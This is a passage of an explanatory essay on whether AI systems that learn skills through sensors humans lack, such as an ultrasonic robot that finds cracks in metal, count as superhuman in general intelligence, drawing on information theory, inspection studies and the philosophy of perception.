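# Learning Skills Humans Cannot: Sensors, Learning Ability and the Definition of Superhuman General Intelligence

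## The question and the argument behind it

Machines can carry sensors that people lack, and a learning system connected to such a sensor may pick up skills that no person can learn. Researchers disagree about whether this would make the system's general intelligence superhuman. Some judge general intelligence by what a system is able to learn, and on that view a machine that learns what people cannot may already be superhuman. Others judge it against the range of things people can do, and would call the same machine a specialized system with an unusual sensor. The dispute affects what artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) mean, because both terms compare machines with people, and the comparison can be of what they can do or of what they can learn to do.

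### A robot that finds cracks by echo

Suppose a robot must find cracks hidden inside metal parts. Its ultrasonic emitter sends short pulses of sound into the metal, and several microphones pick up the echoes. At first its guesses are no better than chance. After practicing on many parts and being given the correct answer for each, it gets most of them right.

*Ultrasonic Testing*, a guide from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, explains that sound bounces off any boundary inside the material, that the echo's delay gives the distance to the boundary, and that its timing and strength together help identify the flaw. Sound crosses steel at nearly six kilometres a second, so the echo from a crack three centimetres below the surface returns after about ten microseconds.

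People can't hear any of this, because human hearing stops at about 20 kHz and most flaw detection uses 500 kHz to 10 MHz, according to *What is Ultrasound?*, a tutorial from the equipment maker Evident. High frequencies help because ultrasound's short wavelength makes it reflect off very small surfaces, as Southern Illinois University explains on its engineering pages. In steel, a 5 MHz wave is a little over a millimetre long, while a 20 kHz wave is about 30 centimetres long and would pass a small crack almost undisturbed. Megahertz sound travels badly through air, so the robot's "microphones" have to press against the metal, usually with a gel or liquid in between.

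Machines of roughly this kind exist. *Your Full Guide to Robotic Infrastructure Inspection* (Singh, 2026) describes robots that carry ultrasonic probes and use AI to assess damage to bridges, pipelines and similar structures. In October 2026, idw's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced an AI assistant from BAM, Germany's federal materials-testing institute, and its partners. The assistant uses ultrasonic data to help inspectors detect and assess defects, for example in welds.

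### How such a system learns

A learning system uses a mathematical function to turn an input into an output. For the robot, the input is a record of echoes and the output is whether there is a crack. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a modern neural network may have millions of them or far more. Feedback is information about how good the output was. During training, a procedure uses the feedback to change each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

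Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, did this with a weld in a stainless-steel pipe. The pipe had three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 millimetres deep. Three examples are far too few to train on, so the team cut the crack echoes out of the scan, rescaled them and inserted them elsewhere in the data, which produced 20,000 labelled variations. They moved some crack-free patches in the same way so that the network could not succeed by detecting the edits.

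Their measure of error was a standard one, binary cross-entropy. Let *p* be the probability of a crack that the network assigns to a scan, and let *y* be 1 if the scan has a crack and 0 if it has none. Then

error = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

For a scan with a crack, an output of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest errors and change the parameters the most. Training ran for a hundred rounds of 10,000 scans each.

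After that the parameters stayed fixed. The team gave the finished network and three experienced inspectors the same 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks. The network found every crack, the smallest measuring 0.9 millimetres, and raised no false alarms. The inspectors raised 2, 36 and 917 false alarms. The crack size at which each inspector reached 90% detection, at the usual 95% confidence, ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 millimetres. However, all the test images came from the same three cracks, and Virkkunen and colleagues did not expect the network to work on cracks in general without modification. Six years later Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in work for the US nuclear regulator, reported that machine-learning systems were close to passing the performance tests for ultrasonic inspection of certain reactor-vessel parts. They added in the abstract of their talk, *Evaluation of Machine Learning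 Models for Automated Data Analysis*, that research was then focused more on assisting human analysts than on full automation.

The difference between training and use matters for any claim about intelligence. A network with fixed parameters has a skill, but the ability to learn belongs to the combination of network design and training procedure that produced those parameters. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From AGI to ASI*. They argue that an idealised learner should be compared with the architecture and training algorithm of today's language models, because a trained model has already done its learning. The distinction is less clear in people, who go on learning while they work. Some machines do too, and the robot could be one of them.

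### Terms

A sensor is a device that turns a physical quantity into a signal a system can process, as the robot's receivers turn vibration into voltage. A sense is a sensor together with the processing that lets its signals guide perception and action. Philosophers dispute whether a sense also requires experience. A skill is a reliable ability to do a specified task under stated conditions, such as finding nine out of ten cracks deeper than a millimetre in steel pipe.

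Learning ability is the capacity to acquire new skills, judged by how many skills a system can acquire and how much data, time and computation each takes. Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance. A robot might learn quickly but have little breadth so far, or have great breadth but be unable to learn anything more.

AGI usually means an AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks, and ASI usually means one far above human level across virtually all domains. Formal definitions vary a lot in how they set the level and which tasks they include.

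### The argument that learning ability is enough

The argument has five steps and concludes that the robot has superhuman intelligence, or at least that a better robot of the same kind could have it.

1. A general learner can learn any skill for which it has informative input, feedback and enough capacity.
2. Sensors can supply signals that humans do not receive.
3. So a general learner with such sensors can learn skills that humans cannot.
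4. Being able to learn more than humans can is what makes general intelligence superhuman.
5. So a system does not need human-level breadth to be superhuman in general intelligence.

Yampolskiy (2020) gives an early, blunt version of step 4 in *Human ≠ AGI*, defining an agent as general "if it can learn anything another agent can learn". Yampolskiy divides all tasks into those that people can learn and those that no person can, and concludes that humans are not general intelligences. A machine could therefore be more general than a person, and human performance is no longer the natural endpoint.

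Step 5 has more recent defenders. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to judge AI by how fast it learns useful tasks, including tasks outside the human repertoire, without requiring it to master that repertoire as a whole. They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their examples of things animals do and people cannot do at a high level include echolocation, which is close to what the robot does. They would probably accept the substance of step 5 but object to its wording, because they avoid the word "general" for their own proposal.

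### The argument that it is not

The opposing case starts from the meaning of "general".

- **A.** "General", said of intelligence, takes its meaning from people. A generally intelligent system covers the human range of tasks, or else it learns in the way humans learn.
- **B.** To be superhuman in general intelligence, a system must therefore surpass people across that range, or at that way of learning.
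- **C.** An added sense gives a system only another narrow skill.
- **D.** So learning skills from an added sense does not make a system's general intelligence superhuman.

Much current work on measuring AI fits the part of premise A about range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, begins with a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Finding cracks by ultrasound would add little to a score based on such a list, however well the robot did it.

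Bats are an example for premise C that closely resembles the robot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which mentions bats alongside calculators and chess programs. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and Bostrom classes this as superhuman performance "in narrow domains", but nobody thinks bats are superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction for machines. They don't count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as ASI, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

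A person can accept the part of premise A about ways of learning without caring about range. On this view, the robot falls short because engineers chose its network, prepared its examples and labelled every one of them, whereas a child supposedly works things out from scratch. Even a robot with enormous breadth could fall short in this way.

### Which steps are matters of fact

Step 2 is a factual claim, and the frequencies above are enough to establish it. People cannot hear sound at 5 MHz, but a cheap probe can detect it.

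Step 1 also looks factual, but it can become a definition unnoticed. If a "general learner" is by definition a system that learns whatever its evidence and capacity allow, the step is trivially true and the open question is whether any such system exists. When a network fails to learn something, a defender of the step can also always reply that the input was not informative enough or the network was too small. Testing the step therefore requires fixing the data, time and computation in advance. Even then, the list of conditions may be incomplete. Virkkunen and colleagues report that their network sometimes failed to train, and that restarting it from different random values was enough to fix this. Some supporters of the learning view also reject an unlimited version of step 1. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system with finite resources could be good at everything computable.

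Step 4 depends on two choices of definition, so no experiment on the robot could settle it. The first is whether to count what a system can learn or what it can already do. The second is what "more" means. The robot can learn something that people cannot, but because it senses only echoes, it will never learn to read a newspaper. If "more" means everything people can learn plus something else, as Yampolskiy's definition implies, the robot does not qualify. If it means a larger number of skills, or more valuable ones, someone has to decide how to count or weigh them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can do so without being arbitrary, because there are so many possible goals and environments. The same doubt applies to premise B, because "across that range" also requires a list of tasks and a weight for each.

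Step 5 is also a matter of definition, and it does not follow from preferring learning to doing alone. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan on which an AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". This definition is about learning but keeps human breadth as the standard.

Premise A is a proposal about what a word should mean, though facts about how researchers use the word have some bearing on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human standard anthropocentric and point out that people cannot detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. Morris and colleagues still measure performance against humans, but they define AGI by capabilities, not processes, and so drop the requirement about ways of learning. Whether humans learn from scratch is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

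Premise C is largely empirical. According to ASNT, the same ultrasonic equipment that finds cracks also measures the thickness of a pipe wall and the stress in a bolt. An experimenter could test whether a robot that has learned one of these jobs learns the next one faster. Whether the robot has learned one narrow skill or a family of skills still depends on how one divides up tasks.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if people have no other way to learn the skill. But human inspectors do find cracks with ultrasound, using an instrument that shows the echoes as a picture on a screen, which a person can learn to read with enough training. In the test by Virkkunen and colleagues, the inspectors and the network worked from the same scans. So whether the robot has learned something that humans "cannot" depends partly on whether a person with a screen counts, which is a matter of definition,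 and partly on how good such a person can get, which is an empirical question.

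## What it means to say that humans cannot learn a skill

It isn't obvious that the robot has learned something people cannot learn, because a technician with a screen can also find cracks that nobody can hear. This is unclear largely because the word "cannot" covers several different situations.

### Kinds of inability

People cannot learn to tell by eye whether a steel plate has a crack inside it if the surface looks the same either way. This is an input-limited skill, meaning one that people lack because the signal it needs does not reach them.

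A processing-limited skill is one that people lack even though the signal reaches them, because they cannot learn to use the signal well or fast enough. Reading an encrypted letter is an example, since the reader sees every character but learns nothing about the sender's plans.

Being too slow at a task is different from being unable to use the signal at all. Anyone who knows long multiplication can multiply two 100-digit numbers. This takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, or nearly three hours at one per second, not counting the additions. If the task allows only one second, no person can do it, but it would be odd to say that people cannot learn to multiply.

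People also lack some skills only because they haven't practiced them. Most sighted people couldn't find a doorway by clicking their tongues and listening, though some blind people can after long practice. An untrained person and a person at the limit of human ability can fail in the same way, even when both have the evidence they need. To show that people cannot learn a skill, an experimenter needs to test people who have practiced it a great deal, with good feedback, and have stopped improving.

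Whether people can learn a skill also depends on how the task is described and which people are considered. "Find the cracks in this plate" is a different skill from "find the cracks by ultrasound", because a person can do the first with a saw, though this destroys the plate. Virkkunen and colleagues tested three inspectors, who differed so much in their false alarms that "what people can do" describes none of them well. A claim that no person can learn a skill has to be about the best-trained people.

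### What no amount of learning can recover

Input-limited skills have a limit that mathematicians can prove. Let *Y* be what the learner wants to know, here whether the plate has a crack. Let *X* be everything about the plate that reaches the learner, and let *Z* be whatever the learner works out from *X*, which could be a hunch or the output of a network with a billion parameters. The mutual information between *Y* and *X* measures how much *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*:

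*I*(*Y*;*X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of *Y*, meaning the uncertainty before the evidence arrives, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If *Y* affects *X* and nothing else that the learner has access to, and *Z* comes from *X* alone, then

*I*(*Y*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*;*X*).

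By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on the evidence can produce more information about the crack than the evidence contains. Training changes the calculation but not the evidence, so this limit applies to the best possible learner as well as to a beginner.

Suppose half of all plates have a crack and the surface gives no clue. Then *H*(*Y*) is one bit, *I*(*Y*;*X*) is zero, and every guess based on looking is right 50% of the time. Now add an ultrasonic probe whose reading ("crack" or "no crack") is right 90% of the time for both kinds of plate. A learner who simply believes it is right 90% of the time. With three independent readings and a majority vote, the answer is right when all three are correct or exactly two are:

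0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

| Evidence | Information about the crack | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 0 bits | 50% |
| One reading | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Three readings | 0.86 bits | 97.2% |
| Only the result of the vote on those three | 0.82 bits | 97.2% |

The last two rows illustrate the inequality. Someone who hears only the result of the vote doesn't know whether it was unanimous, and a two-to-one vote is much less reliable than a unanimous one. The result therefore contains slightly less information than the readings, although both lead to the same best yes-or-no guess.

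Three readings are better than one because each is a new measurement of the metal. Thinking about one reading three times would leave the learner's accuracy at 90%. The errors in the readings must also be independent. If the errors come from cracks that lie edge-on to the beam and reflect little sound, three readings from the same position may all miss the same cracks, in which case voting would not improve accuracy.

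Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as the plate example. A crack may let rust seep out or change how the metal sounds when tapped, and then *X* includes the stain and the sound. Whether a task is "input-limited" is often a matter of degree, because *X* may contain a little information, but too little for any learner to do the task well.

The inequality applies equally to the robot, so no network can find a crack that doesn't affect the echoes. The network reliably found cracks much smaller than those the inspectors reliably found, so the images must have contained information about those cracks. If the inspectors' screens also showed that information, the inspectors did not make full use of it.

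### Information that is there but unusable

Mutual information does not measure how hard the evidence is to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

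Their remedy is to define information relative to an observer. Let *V* be the set of prediction rules the observer is able to use. A rule *f* takes the evidence *x* and gives a probability to each possible answer *y*. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average error of the best available rule:

*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = the lowest average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*) over all rules *f* in *V*.

Usable information is the improvement over having no evidence at all, written ∅:

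*I*ᵥ(*X*→*Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*).

The error being averaged is the same cross-entropy used to train the crack-finding network. A network's average error on new scans therefore gives a rough estimate of how much usable information the scans contain for networks of that design.

If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, it can fall almost to zero. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common encryption scheme. The plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, but a reader with only ordinary language skills gets almost no usable information from the encrypted text and a lot from the plain text.

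These quantities define the two main kinds of inability more precisely. A skill is input-limited for people when *I*(*Y*;*X*) is too small for any learner to succeed. It is processing-limited when *I*(*Y*;*X*) is large enough but *I*ᵥ(*X*→*Y*) is too small, where *V* is the set of rules people can learn to apply.

Xu and colleagues describe computation as creating usable information "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses their measure to test datasets, says that a good transformation makes existing information easier to use without creating any, so it does not violate the inequality. This more careful description is better here, because the first might suggest that a capable enough network could do without the ultrasonic probe.

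The weak point of the formula is *V*, because nobody can list the rules that people can learn, and the list grows with schooling, paper and time. For example, a patient person with the key could decrypt an RSA message by hand. So the formula isn't enough to determine whether a skill is beyond people, but it shows that such a claim must specify how much training people get, how long they have, and which tools they may use.

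### The technician's screen

An ultrasonic flaw detector plots the strength of the returning sound against its delay. If the plot were perfect, a technician could read the original numbers off it and would have all the information the robot has. Would the robot still have a skill that humans lack?

The robot can learn a skill that an unaided person cannot, but this comparison is not very interesting. An unaided person has no evidence, so the robot would win even with a mediocre network.

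The robot has no skill that a trained technician lacks, because both find cracks. They differ in how well they find them. Virkkunen and colleagues measured a large difference, but two things complicate that finding.

A screen can keep information from the person viewing it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Some of the alterations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display, so the viewer never receives them, though researchers had taken people's indifference to these alterations as a sign that human and machine vision work very differently. A network that reads echo strengths straight from a file could likewise use differences that a screen rounds away, so a human inspector working from the same file may not have the same input.

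The other is training. Human inspectors also learn from artificially inserted flaws, and Virkkunen and colleagues mention that this had already proved successful. But the network had far more practice, going through a million scans in all, each with the correct answer attached. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. That much training is long but possible, and until some inspectors have done it, part of the gap may come from the network's greater practice.

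An inspector who "cannot find one-millimetre cracks" may still find some of them. Engineers describe inspection by the probability of detection, and the usual standard for reliability is 90%. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) points out that this probability differs between flaws of the same size, depending on their other characteristics and on the inspection conditions, and that traditional estimates average over these differences. An average of 60% could mean that the inspector has a 60% chance of detecting each crack, or that six cracks in ten are easy to detect and the other four return no usable echo. Better training might help in the first case, but the second requires another probe or another angle.

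### Displays that nobody can follow

A screen helps only if a person can keep up with it. If the robot records the echo from a 5 MHz probe twenty million times a second, with eight bits for each measurement, one receiver produces 160 million bits a second. The human retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, according to an estimate in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026). The signal would therefore have to be compressed to get through the eye as fast as it arrives.

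People can act on only a small fraction of the data their senses gather. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while a person's overall throughput is about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that throughput measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of their behaviour people can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the outcome, but many other variations in the movement don't count. A fast typist strikes about ten keys a second, and each letter of English contributes roughly one bit once the preceding letters are known, so the typist's throughput is about 10 bits a second.

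The limit of 10 bits a second applies to the decisions people make, not to the information they are shown. The view through a window exceeds that rate by a factor of millions, and people cope by ignoring almost all of it. If half of all parts are cracked, judging one part a second takes one bit a second, which is easy. Judging a thousand parts a second takes a thousand bits a second, far more than even speech, which conveys about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. No single inspector could keep up, however clear the picture, although a large team could share the work.

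*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* also reports an objection to the figure of 10 bits a second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say makes up most of what a person processes. If they are right, a person might learn to use a much richer signal to keep a machine balanced than to answer questions about it.

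A person who is too slow to interpret a signal live can often use a recording. A technician looking for a crack can replay the echo slowly, because the crack stays where it is. A recording doesn't help someone who has to react before the signal changes. So whether being too slow means being unable depends on the task's deadline, which is separate from how well the person understands the signal.

Too many dimensions cause a different difficulty. Suppose each of the 64 elements in an array sends a pulse in turn while all 64 record the echoes. One position of the array then yields 64 × 64 = 4,096 echo traces. A technician could page through them, but would find it very hard to notice a crack that appears only as a faint pattern across hundreds of traces. By the definitions above, this is a processing limit, because every trace is available to the technician. In practice, a computer combines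 the traces into one picture, which people read quite well.

By then the computer is doing part of the work, and it can do more. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* describes a common arrangement in which a learning algorithm marks the suspicious regions of an image and a human inspector examines them and makes the final decision. If the screen instead showed the word "crack", reading it would take no skill at finding cracks. The skill moves from the person to the instrument between the plotted echo and the displayed word, but there is no obvious point at which this happens.

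### Is the instrument part of the person?

If the flaw detector is part of the technician, as eyes are, then humans can sense ultrasound. The best-known argument for drawing the boundary of a person this widely is in *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998).

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. Imagining a 90-degree turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Using the button takes about 300, including the time to choose it, and players press it partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and Clark and Chalmers see no good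 reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. A person and a tool then form a "coupled system", and removing the tool lowers the system's competence much as removing part of the brain would. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applied the same view to people working with AI and argued that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature.

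An obvious reply is that a person can easily leave a flaw detector behind. Clark and Chalmers consider a similar objection, that the real mind is only what a person can bring to every task. They answer that reliability is what counts, and that a brain also stops working properly during sleep or drunkenness. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. They argue that Otto believes what the notebook says even before he looks it up, for four reasons: he always consults it, he can access it easily, he trusts it automatically, and he endorsed its contents when he wrote them down. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary.

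The flaw detector meets these conditions only partly. Technicians consult it constantly while working and can read it at a glance. But they don't trust it automatically, and shouldn't, because the far wall of a pipe or the edge of a weld also sends back an echo, and much of their expertise lies in doubting what looks like a crack. The detector fails the fourth condition because every reading is new, so the technician can't have endorsed it before. That isn't decisive, because Clark and Chalmers wrote the conditions for stored beliefs, and people can't endorse what they see before they see it either. The Tetris argument is more relevant to a sensing instrument.

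Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. If a mathematician uses a pencil to add two and two, that doesn't mean the pencil is thinking. Something can be connected to a system without being part of it, as nerves are connected to the muscles they drive. On their view, a process is cognitive because of its own nature. They propose that cognition involves "non-derived" content, meaning states that are about something without depending on a social convention, unlike a stop sign, whose meaning depends on one. They add that the evidence suggests tools process information by different principles from brains.

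The pencil joke is good but not quite fair, because Clark and Chalmers argue from what the tool does as well as from its connection to the user, and a pencil does much less than the Tetris button. Adams and Aizawa make a stronger objection when they ask for an account of what makes a process cognitive, though they concede that psychology has no well-established theory of this.

A comparison of people with machines should apply the same rule to both, whichever side of this dispute is right. If instruments count as part of their users, both the technician and the robot can sense ultrasound. If they don't, neither probe counts, and the comparison is between a network that receives numbers and a brain that receives a picture. The robot has an advantage in kind only if its probe counts as part of it and the technician's probe does not. The robot's probe can be removed, so the fact that engineers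 built it in is a weak reason to treat the two differently.

Parity becomes awkward if a person carries the trained network on a phone, consults it constantly and trusts it completely. The network's skill would then seem to belong to the person by the test for Otto's notebook, and no machine small enough to carry could have a skill that people lack. So when comparing people with machines, it makes more sense to allow people instruments that present the signal but not instruments that interpret it, although the line between the two is blurred.

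### Chess, heat and matching colours

Skill at chess depends almost entirely on processing, because both players can see the whole board and better sensors would not help. In principle the position and the rules determine the best moves, just as an encrypted message determines its plain text, but working them out is difficult. Computers have been far better at this than people for decades. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans in general are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is good only in comparison with other people. They take this as an example of how narrow human adaptability is.

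But some of the gap between people and machines comes from a lack of speed, and some from a lack of teaching. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't yet have. A program that examines a million positions before it moves has an advantage in speed, since a person would need eleven and a half days to do the same at one position a second. Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn any of the rest.

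They worked with AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to plans, and kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters first solved puzzles built around the remaining ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

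All four players improved, from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the last improvement amounts to one extra puzzle. There was no comparison group, and the final puzzles may have been easier or harder than the first ones. Still, the players' comments suggest that they learned something. One player missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles on one idea, to place one's own pieces better while restricting the opponent's. In one of those puzzles, the program lured an enemy pawn forward so that a queen sacrifice would work later. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the same player found the program's move in two of four new puzzles on that idea. Another idea, to value space over captured pieces, was not learned.

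So at least a little of AlphaZero's superiority came from knowledge that nobody had taught people. It is hard to say how much, because Schut and colleagues had already filtered out the ideas that another AI system could not learn. None of the grandmasters came close to playing like AlphaZero. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people cannot reach the level of the best programs, but this is partly because people calculate slowly, partly because they have not been taught some of what the programs know, and possibly because they are unable to grasp some ideas, and how much each reason contributes is unknown.

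Spotting people by their body heat is at the opposite extreme, because humans lack only the signal and can already interpret the shapes. A warm body radiates mostly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, more than ten times longer than any light the eye responds to. Skin can sense some heat radiation, such as that from a hot stove nearby, but it can't form an image of a person hiding behind a bush at night. A thermal camera turns the radiation into an ordinary picture, in which almost anyone can spot the person without special training.

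Colours that look identical but have different spectra are a more awkward case because the light does enter the eye. Pure yellow light, for example, can look the same as a suitable mixture of red and green light. The eye has three types of colour receptor, and each type adds up the light across all wavelengths, giving more weight to some than to others. A spectrum recorded at 31 wavelengths is a list of 31 numbers, and the receptors reduce it to three. Any two spectra that give the same three numbers look the same.

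The data-processing inequality applies from that point on. If *X* is the response of the receptors, it contains no information about which of the two lights is present, and no training can restore that information. Telling the lights apart is therefore an input-limited skill. The difference between them reaches the surface of the eye, but a signal counts as reaching a person only if the receptors preserve it. Anyone can tell the lights apart through a deep red filter, which makes the pure yellow look dark while the mixture still glows red.

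### Which inabilities bear on intelligence

Firestone borrows a method from developmental and animal psychology that suits all these cases. It separates what a creature knows (competence) from what it manages to do in a given test (performance). Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they drop toys mainly because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the whole explanation.

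The same method works for comparing people and machines. In one experiment that Firestone describes, researchers designed altered images to fool a network even after the images passed through a model of the human retina. These images also fooled people who saw them briefly. Part of what had looked like a difference between minds arose because the network received a digital file while people saw the image through an eye. Firestone asks whether machines process information as people do and sets aside whether they are intelligent, but an inability can be tested in the same way, by removing the difference in equipment and checking whether the inability remains.

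Input-limited skills are not evidence about intelligence, because a thermal camera or a red filter removes the inability at once and leaves the person's mind as it was. A machine that can do something only because it has a sensor people lack is better equipped, but this does not show that it learns better. A lack of training is equally uninformative, since it reflects how people have spent their time.

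Human slowness is harder to classify. Learning ability includes speed of learning, so a machine that masters new tasks in far less time than people need has an advantage that matters. Carrying out a known procedure very fast is a weaker claim to superhuman general intelligence. It can make a machine very useful, but pocket calculators have done it for half a century and are not generally considered intelligent.

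Of these limits, processing limits bear most directly on intelligence, because human and machine have the same evidence and one gets more out of it. Even then, the result covers only one task, and a chess program may be unable to do anything else. The robot's success could therefore count as evidence of greater intelligence only to the extent that it outperforms trained people who have the same echoes, and the ultrasonic probe contributes nothing to that margin. Measuring the margin properly would mean giving inspectors a display that preserves everything the network uses, along with something like its million labelled examples, and checking whether they still did worse than the network once they had stopped improving.

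## When a sensor amounts to a sense

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on when the room gets cold. Its sensor's signal controls an action, but few people would say that a thermostat has a sense of temperature. If the ultrasonic robot is only a more elaborate thermostat, its probe is a measuring instrument and the robot has not gained a sense.

### What a thermostat lacks

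Cells that respond to carbon dioxide in the blood help control how fast a person breathes, much as a thermostat controls heating, but they aren't usually counted as a sense. Matthen, in *The Individuation of the Senses*, asks why. One answer is that people don't experience their carbon dioxide level, though they can infer it when they notice they are breathing hard. Matthen doubts that conscious experience works as a general test for a sense, partly because honeybees have vision and nobody knows whether they are conscious.

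Matthen's own definition requires a sense to have receptors that turn physical energy into a signal, and processing dedicated to extracting information from it. The results must also feed into a shared system that combines them with the other senses and the animal's goals, and allows the animal to learn from them. For example, a bee that sees a promising flower may still fly away because it has detected a predator. Someone who always makes coffee while preparing breakfast may find her stomach growling at the smell of coffee, even on days when she skips the meal.

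Such learning barely involves bodily monitors. In Matthen's example, a woman does yoga in a hot room, where her blood pressure rises and she sweats. When she does the same exercise in the cold, her blood pressure rises but she doesn't sweat, even though high blood pressure had always coincided with heat. Matthen adds that there is little research on this and that some weak associations may form.

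By this definition the thermostat has no sense, because its reading has only one effect and nothing else in the device can change that response. The network that Virkkunen and colleagues trained has none either, since it only turns a scan into a probability. A robot with the same probe would come much closer to having a sense if it learned to recheck a faint echo where its camera shows rust, or to ignore a strong echo where the drawings show a weld.

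### Grice's four criteria

If the robot has a sense, it could be a new one or a familiar one working in an unfamiliar way. Philosophers usually approach this question through *Some Remarks about the Senses*, a 1962 paper by H. P. Grice that Noë and Thompson (2002) included in their anthology *Vision and Mind*. Grice lists four things that might distinguish one sense from another: the properties it detects, the special character of the experience, the physical stimulus, and the organ and its connections to the brain.

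If senses are defined by their stimuli, the robot hears, because ultrasound is a pressure wave like any other sound. A dog that responds to a 30 kHz whistle has a wider range of hearing than humans, not an extra sense. But radio waves and light are also the same kind of wave at different frequencies, and it would be odd to say that a radio receiver sees. The criterion therefore works only after someone has decided how finely to divide the stimuli.

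Comparing organs suggests the opposite conclusion. The robot's receivers press against the metal, more like fingertips than ears, and pass their signals to an artificial network, which would make its sense new. But by the same reasoning, a robot with a camera doesn't see, because a camera isn't built like an eye. An organ's appearance can also mislead. *Nonhuman Animal Senses* (Keeley, 2013) describes the star-nosed mole, whose strange fleshy nose some biologists took for a detector of electricity or chemicals until research showed that it is an organ of touch.

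Keeley has also argued that an organ's history matters. As Matthen reports, a 9-volt battery produces a sensation on the tongue, but people have no electric sense, because evolution never shaped the tongue to extract information from currents. Sharks do have one, which they use to find prey. The robot has no evolutionary history. Engineers designed its probe for ultrasound, but it isn't clear whether design is the right kind of history.

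The properties detected seem a more natural basis, since people see colours and hear pitch, but different senses can detect the same property. Grice imagines a man with a coin in each hand who says that one looks larger than the other, though they feel the same size. Suppose seeing just means detecting colours and spatial properties, and feeling just means detecting warmth, hardness and spatial properties. Then the man detects colours, warmth, a difference in size and an equality in size, and this list doesn't show whether he sees or feels the difference. The same problem arises for the robot, because it detects the size and position of cracks, which people can see when a crack is on the surface. A defender of the criterion could pick a property that only the robot detects directly, such as how strongly a boundary reflects sound. Matthen replies to all such proposals that a property doesn't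 belong to a sense by its own nature. Something about the receptors or the experience has to make colour visual, so this criterion depends on another one.

Grice concludes that experience can't be left out. He imagines Martians with two pairs of eyes, one above the other. They have one verb for perceiving colours and shapes with the upper pair and another for doing so with the lower. The two pairs are similar organs that respond to light and detect the same properties, so by those criteria both verbs should mean seeing. But if the Martians said that the two ways of perceiving were completely different, Grice would be inclined to say that at least one of the two was not seeing.

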